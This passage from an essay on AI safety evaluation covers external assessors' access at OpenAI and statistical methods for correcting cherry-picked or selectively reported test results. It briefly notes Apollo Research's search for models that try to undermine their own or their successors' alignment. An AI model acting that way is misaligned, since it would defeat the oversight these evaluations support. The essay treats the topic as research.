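| Which models and internal tests Transluce can examine | Both sides agreed a selection; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
| Which of its own tests Transluce runs | Transluce, using some of its own tools on the available models |
| Who works on site | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's approval |
| What the report concludes | Transluce |
| What the public can read | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

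Transluce says that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Their access is also limited. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

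Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who could point out what the assessors are missing, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

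The two limits on what Transluce can publish could bias its report in different ways. The ban on results from internal-only models applies whatever Transluce finds, so it doesn't favour good results for any model that OpenAI has already released. But OpenAI can request redactions after reading the report, so its requests could depend on the findings. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce has also promised to list the access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know about at least some of the evidence it wanted but could not examine.

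## Updates that allow for the choice of tests

An evaluator who learns how someone selected a result still has to work out how far the result should change their beliefs. There are several methods, which differ mainly in how much the evaluator needs to know about the selection.

### Putting the selection rule into the likelihood

If the evaluator knows the selection rule, they can condition on the selected report. Suppose they think a system's harm rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%, and a developer reports a suite of 100 independent prompts with no harmful responses. If the developer planned only one suite, the probability of a clean result is 0.98^100 = 0.1326 at the higher rate and 0.999^100 = 0.9048 at the lower. The probability of the lower rate therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.87.

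Suppose the developer ran five such suites and reported only the best. The report will be clean if at least one suite is clean. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − 0.1326)^5 = 0.509 at the higher rate and almost exactly 1 at the lower. A clean report therefore raises the probability of the lower rate only to 1/(1 + 0.509) = 0.66.

| Suites run | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the lower rate after a clean report | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

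An evaluator who doesn't know how many suites there were can average the likelihoods. If one suite and ten suites seem equally likely beforehand, the posterior is 0.68. Averaging the two posteriors in the table would give 0.72, which is too high, because a clean report is evidence that the developer had more attempts.

The calculation assumes that the suites are independent and share one harm rate. If the developer had rerun the same prompts and got the same responses each time, the extra attempts would have made no difference and 0.87 would be right. The correction also can't recover the results the developer left out. Across all 500 prompts, the evaluator would expect about ten harmful responses at the higher rate and fewer than one at the lower, so the full record would nearly always show which rate was correct.

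### Recording the probability of each test

Some evaluators want to concentrate on the prompts most likely to reveal something. A Bayesian can ignore how the prompts were chosen if the update includes every result, but needs a model of how harm varies between prompts. Alternatively, evaluators can pick prompts at random with unequal probabilities, record those probabilities, and use them to reweight the results.

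Take a bank of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 use role-play. The system would respond harmfully to 40 of the role-play prompts and 9 of the others, so the true rate for the bank is 4.9%. If the evaluator gives half of the draws to role-play, about 20.5% of the responses will be harmful. To correct this, each harmful response counts as 1 divided by (1,000 × the probability of drawing that prompt). A harmful role-play response then counts as 0.2 and any other harmful response as 1.8, and the expected average is

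0.5 × 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.049.

The estimate is correct on average for any set of probabilities, as long as none is zero, but its precision varies a great deal.

| Draws given to role-play | Weight of a harmful role-play response | Weight of any other harmful response | Standard error with 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 points |
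| 99% | 0.1 | 90 | 6.4 points |

In the last row, 98% of evaluations would find no harmful response outside role-play and would give an estimate of about 4%. In the other 2%, a single harmful response would add 45 percentage points to the estimate. An evaluator who estimated the standard error from the results would usually underestimate it, because the rare, heavily weighted response would be missing from the data.

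The FAQ method in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* has two protections against this. First, it predicts the new model's result on every question from older models' records, and reweights only the errors in those predictions. Each round's estimate is

average prediction + (result − prediction) / (number of questions × probability of drawing this one),

and the final estimate averages the rounds. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Second, the method spreads a small share of the probability evenly over all the questions. With a share of 5%, no weight can exceed 20.

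In trials on about 2,200 models, 1,500 questions chosen in this way from a test of 12,000 gave an interval as narrow as the one from about 7,500 questions chosen uniformly. The gain was small when almost all the older records were missing. The intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, as intended, but the proof covers only large samples. One simple bound that holds for any sample size would give a margin of 1.57 either way after 1,200 questions, which is too wide to be informative about a score between 0 and 1.

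Small changes to such a method can also break it. The original version could draw the same question twice, which wastes tests. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) prevent repeats in *Pro-Active Inference*, but they had to rebuild the estimator because naive modifications can produce intervals that miss the true value far too often. They also found that their basic formula sometimes underestimated the variance for small samples, so they added a correction. In some of their comparisons on eight datasets, simpler methods such as uniform sampling were more efficient.

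Other adaptive methods use a statistical model instead of weights. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2026) estimate a model's ability after each answer and choose the next question from the five most informative. They needed only 41 of the 5,600 questions in one benchmark, but the result depends on how well their statistical model describes the questions. They also discard questions that more than 95% of earlier models answered correctly. Discarding them makes sense for ranking abilities, but in a safety test it would remove the prompts on which harm is rare, and these may account for most of what happens in ordinary use.

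*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper benchmarking, recommends keeping complete logs of which items an adaptive test used. For reweighting, the log must also include the probability of choosing each item. Even then, the corrected rate describes only the bank of prompts, and reweighting cannot make up for a kind of attack that the bank lacks.

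### Conditioning on having been selected

Often the selection has already happened, and not at random. Selective inference is a branch of statistics for cases where someone looks at the data before deciding what to estimate. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review its methods in *Inference conditional on selection*, and one of their examples is estimating the true quality of whichever candidate scored highest. When they simulated candidates with no real differences, ordinary 90% intervals for the top scorer contained its true value less than 1% of the time.

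One remedy is to widen every interval according to the number of candidates. In a simulation where one candidate really was better, the widened 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worse candidate had won. Neufeld and colleagues argue that the guarantee should hold for whichever candidate wins. Otherwise, people who pick the wrong candidate are also more likely to be misled about how good it is.

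To get that guarantee, the evaluator can condition on the selection. The winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, so the evaluator uses only the part of the normal curve above the runner-up's score. Suppose a developer's best version scores 1,250 on a leaderboard, with a standard error of 10. The 90% intervals for its true score are:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring the selection | 1,234 to 1,266 |
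| Conditional, runner-up at 1,220 | 1,233 to 1,266 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 1,245 | 1,189 to 1,264 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. When the result is close, the winner could easily have come first by luck, so the interval becomes much wider. The average width of such intervals can be infinite, because very close results produce extremely wide ones.

The method also needs a selection rule that can be written down, so it can't be used if someone selected results by looking through them without recording how. In this example, it also needs the runner-up's score, which developers won't have released if they published only the best version.

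Sample splitting avoids both problems. The developer chooses a version using half the prompts and reports its results on the other half. The developer can choose by any method, even an informal one, provided nobody looks at the second half first. Chatbot Arena's fresh votes work in much the same way when the site doesn't pool them with the old ones. The drawback is that half the data contributes nothing to the final estimate. Data carving recovers some of that information, but the calculations are harder and little ready-made software exists for it.

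None of these intervals requires a prior. An evaluator who has a prior can use the interval as a range constraint, as described earlier for results from small samples.

### Keeping every prior that fits the evidence

The calculation for five suites assumed that only two harm rates were possible, which few evaluators could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference, which engineers developed for safety-critical software, requires much weaker assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes how the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable posterior.

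Suppose the evaluator can defend only one statement, that the harm rate has a 50% chance of being 0.1% or lower, and wants to know how confident to be that it is no more than 2%. After one planned suite of 100 clean responses, the prior that gives the lowest confidence puts half of its probability at exactly 0.1%, the rate in that range that makes a clean result least likely. It puts the other half just above 2%, where a system that fails the requirement is most likely to pass the test. The confidence is therefore at least 0.87. If the suite was the best of five, the same prior still gives the lowest confidence, which is now 0.66. The earlier calculation with two rates was therefore already the worst case for this question.

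Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare how many tests such an update needs with how many an ordinary Bayesian update needs. Their assessor wants a probability of about 0.9901 that the software will handle its next 46 tasks without failure. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, that probability is (k + 1)/(k + 47) after k failure-free tests, so 4,602 failure-free tests are enough for the ordinary update.

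The conservative assessor keeps only three facts from that uniform prior:

| Failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 |

This assessor needs 46,861 clean tests, or 42,259 more. The worst prior puts all of the 0.9999 at a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, because a lower rate would make failure less likely in the next 46 tasks and a higher one would make the clean tests less likely. The chance of 46,861 clean tests at this rate is only about 0.000015, but the lower rates started with so little probability that this rate still has 89% of the posterior.

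Most of those tests are needed because the uniform prior is very pessimistic, giving almost no probability to the software being good. An assessor with evidence of careful design would need fewer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative inference because demonstrating very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

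The method can also be too pessimistic to use. If the assessor gives probabilities for only two ranges of failure rate, a single observed failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many successes there have been. This is because the worst prior puts all of the lower range's probability on a failure rate of zero, which the observed failure rules out, and all of the higher range's probability on a rate close to one.

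If assessors doubt that test results are independent, more passes can eventually lower their confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers assessors who allow a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As passes accumulate without a failure, their worst-case confidence rises and then falls towards zero. Even a poor system could pass any number of tests if they are all unrepresentatively easy or the scorer misses failures. A good system with independent results would eventually fail at least once, so a long enough run without failures suggests a faulty test more than a good system. AI evaluators therefore have a reason to spend part of their budget on checking the scorer and varying the prompts.

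The worst posterior shouldn't be treated as a belief, because the worst prior depends on the result. In the example with 100 prompts, the evaluator's confidence that the rate is at most 2% is at least 0.5 before testing. After testing, the lower limit on that confidence is 0.87 if the suite is clean and zero if it isn't. Under the prior that was worst for a clean result, those two limits average to 0.45, which is below the original 0.5, so the averaging property fails.

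### When nobody knows the selection rule

All the corrections so far need some facts about how the result reached the evaluator. An evaluator who has none can still use the reverse CAR update of van Ommen and colleagues, which guards against the least informative sender. Under this update, a given outcome has the same probability after every report compatible with it.

In one of their examples, someone rolls a fair die and announces either "1 to 4" or "3 to 6". After hearing "1 to 4", most people would give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But 3 and 4 are compatible with both announcements, so under reverse CAR they have the same probability after either. By the averaging property, that probability must be the original 1/6. This leaves 2/3 to split equally between 1 and 2, so each gets 1/3. These probabilities would be correct if the speaker tossed a fair coin to choose the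 announcement whenever the die showed 3 or 4.

The evaluator still needs to know which reports were possible. The answer can also depend on how the evaluator scores forecasts, although for some lists of reports, including the one in the Monty Hall puzzle, one answer is best under a wide range of scoring rules. Van Ommen and colleagues admit that few senders try to be as uninformative as possible, and note that a company may simply want to present its performance well. An evaluator who knows that a developer prefers good results should include that preference in the likelihood instead of assuming the worst case.

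Another option is to keep a separate probability distribution for each selection rule the tester might be using, and condition each one on the report. This can leave the evaluator with a less precise probability than before, an effect statisticians call *dilation*. In the earlier example of the tester who piloted two suites, the probability of no danger was 1/3 before the report, but becomes a range from 0 to 1/2 after either report.

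Dilation can make an evaluator abandon a good plan. Suppose that approving a dangerous system means a loss of 100 units, and running a further test that would settle whether it is dangerous means a loss of 80. Before the report, approving has an expected loss of 67 whatever the tester's rule, so the evaluator plans to approve after either report. But whichever report arrives, the worst distribution in the set then makes danger certain, which raises the expected loss from approving to 100. An evaluator who guards against the worst case will now run the test, although they knew beforehand that one of the two reports would come.

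Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals as a switch between two games. An opponent chooses the distribution before the report in the first game and after seeing it in the second. Conditioning every distribution on the report is right for the second game. A tester who settled on a rule before running the pilots is closer to the first, where the evaluator does better to keep to the plan and ignore the report. The two games lead to the same decision if any distribution's probabilities for the reports can be combined with any distribution's conclusions after each report. That condition fails here because the evaluator knows that a third of systems are safe, so no distribution can make danger certain after both possible reports.

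### Fixing the tests in advance

Preventing selection is often easier than correcting for it. One way to prevent it is *preregistration*, which means publishing a plan, or giving it to someone trustworthy, before running the tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, in reply to the objection that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. This seems right, because a developer who can afford hundreds of runs can discard most of them.

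Some reporting standards now include preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether the designers decided in advance on their criteria for including and excluding tasks.

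*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further by committing to test models that did not exist yet. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released later. They could not have adjusted the protocol to suit those models' results. A safety evaluator could copy this design, though a developer who had read the protocol might train the next model to do well on it.

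If the plan covers every run and the tester publishes all the results, there can be no hidden pilots, discarded batches or unannounced changes to the pass mark. But a developer can still register a weak test, such as the 156-prompt suite that was just long enough to reach the approval threshold. Letting an outside party choose the tests removes the developer's influence over the choice, which is then ignorable unless the outsider has private knowledge of the system.

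Under a minimal-information rule, these precautions solve only part of the problem. A fixed plan stops the evaluator from choosing which way the probability of an attack will move, but the evaluator can still predict the direction. Choosing between a red team and a test of ordinary requests by coin toss wouldn't help. If the red team would find a 40% harm rate and the other test 3%, the probability of an attack would become 0.155 or 0.202, which average to 0.178 instead of 0.20. The evaluator also has to fix the attack share or use a different rule.

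The rows below show the difference using the red team's result of 40 harmful responses to 100 attacks, assuming the team planned all 100 attacks in advance and reported every one. Each row keeps the harm rate on ordinary requests at 1% and treats the red team's attacks as typical of real ones.

| Update | P(harm given attack) | P(attack) | Total harm | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal information, using only the rate | 0.40 | 0.155 | 0.070 | The rate is exact, and any surprising rate makes attacks less likely |
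| Minimal information, with the attack share fixed | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.088 | The rate is exact, and the result has no bearing on how common attacks are |
| Beta–binomial model | 0.35 | 0.200 | 0.078 | The attacks are independent, the prior counts for 20 more, and the result has no bearing on how common attacks are |

The first and third figures are fairly close, but for unrelated reasons. The Beta–binomial model gives less than 0.088 because 100 attacks is a small sample. If the red team had found 400 harmful responses in 1,000 attacks, the model's figure would rise to 0.087, while the first figure would stay at 0.070.

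None of the three rows allows for selection. Suppose the red team had sent five batches of 100 and reported only the most successful. Then 40 successes in that batch would suggest a true rate of about 34.5%, because the best of five batches at that rate would average about 40. With the attack share fixed, total harm would be about 0.077, even before giving the prior any weight.
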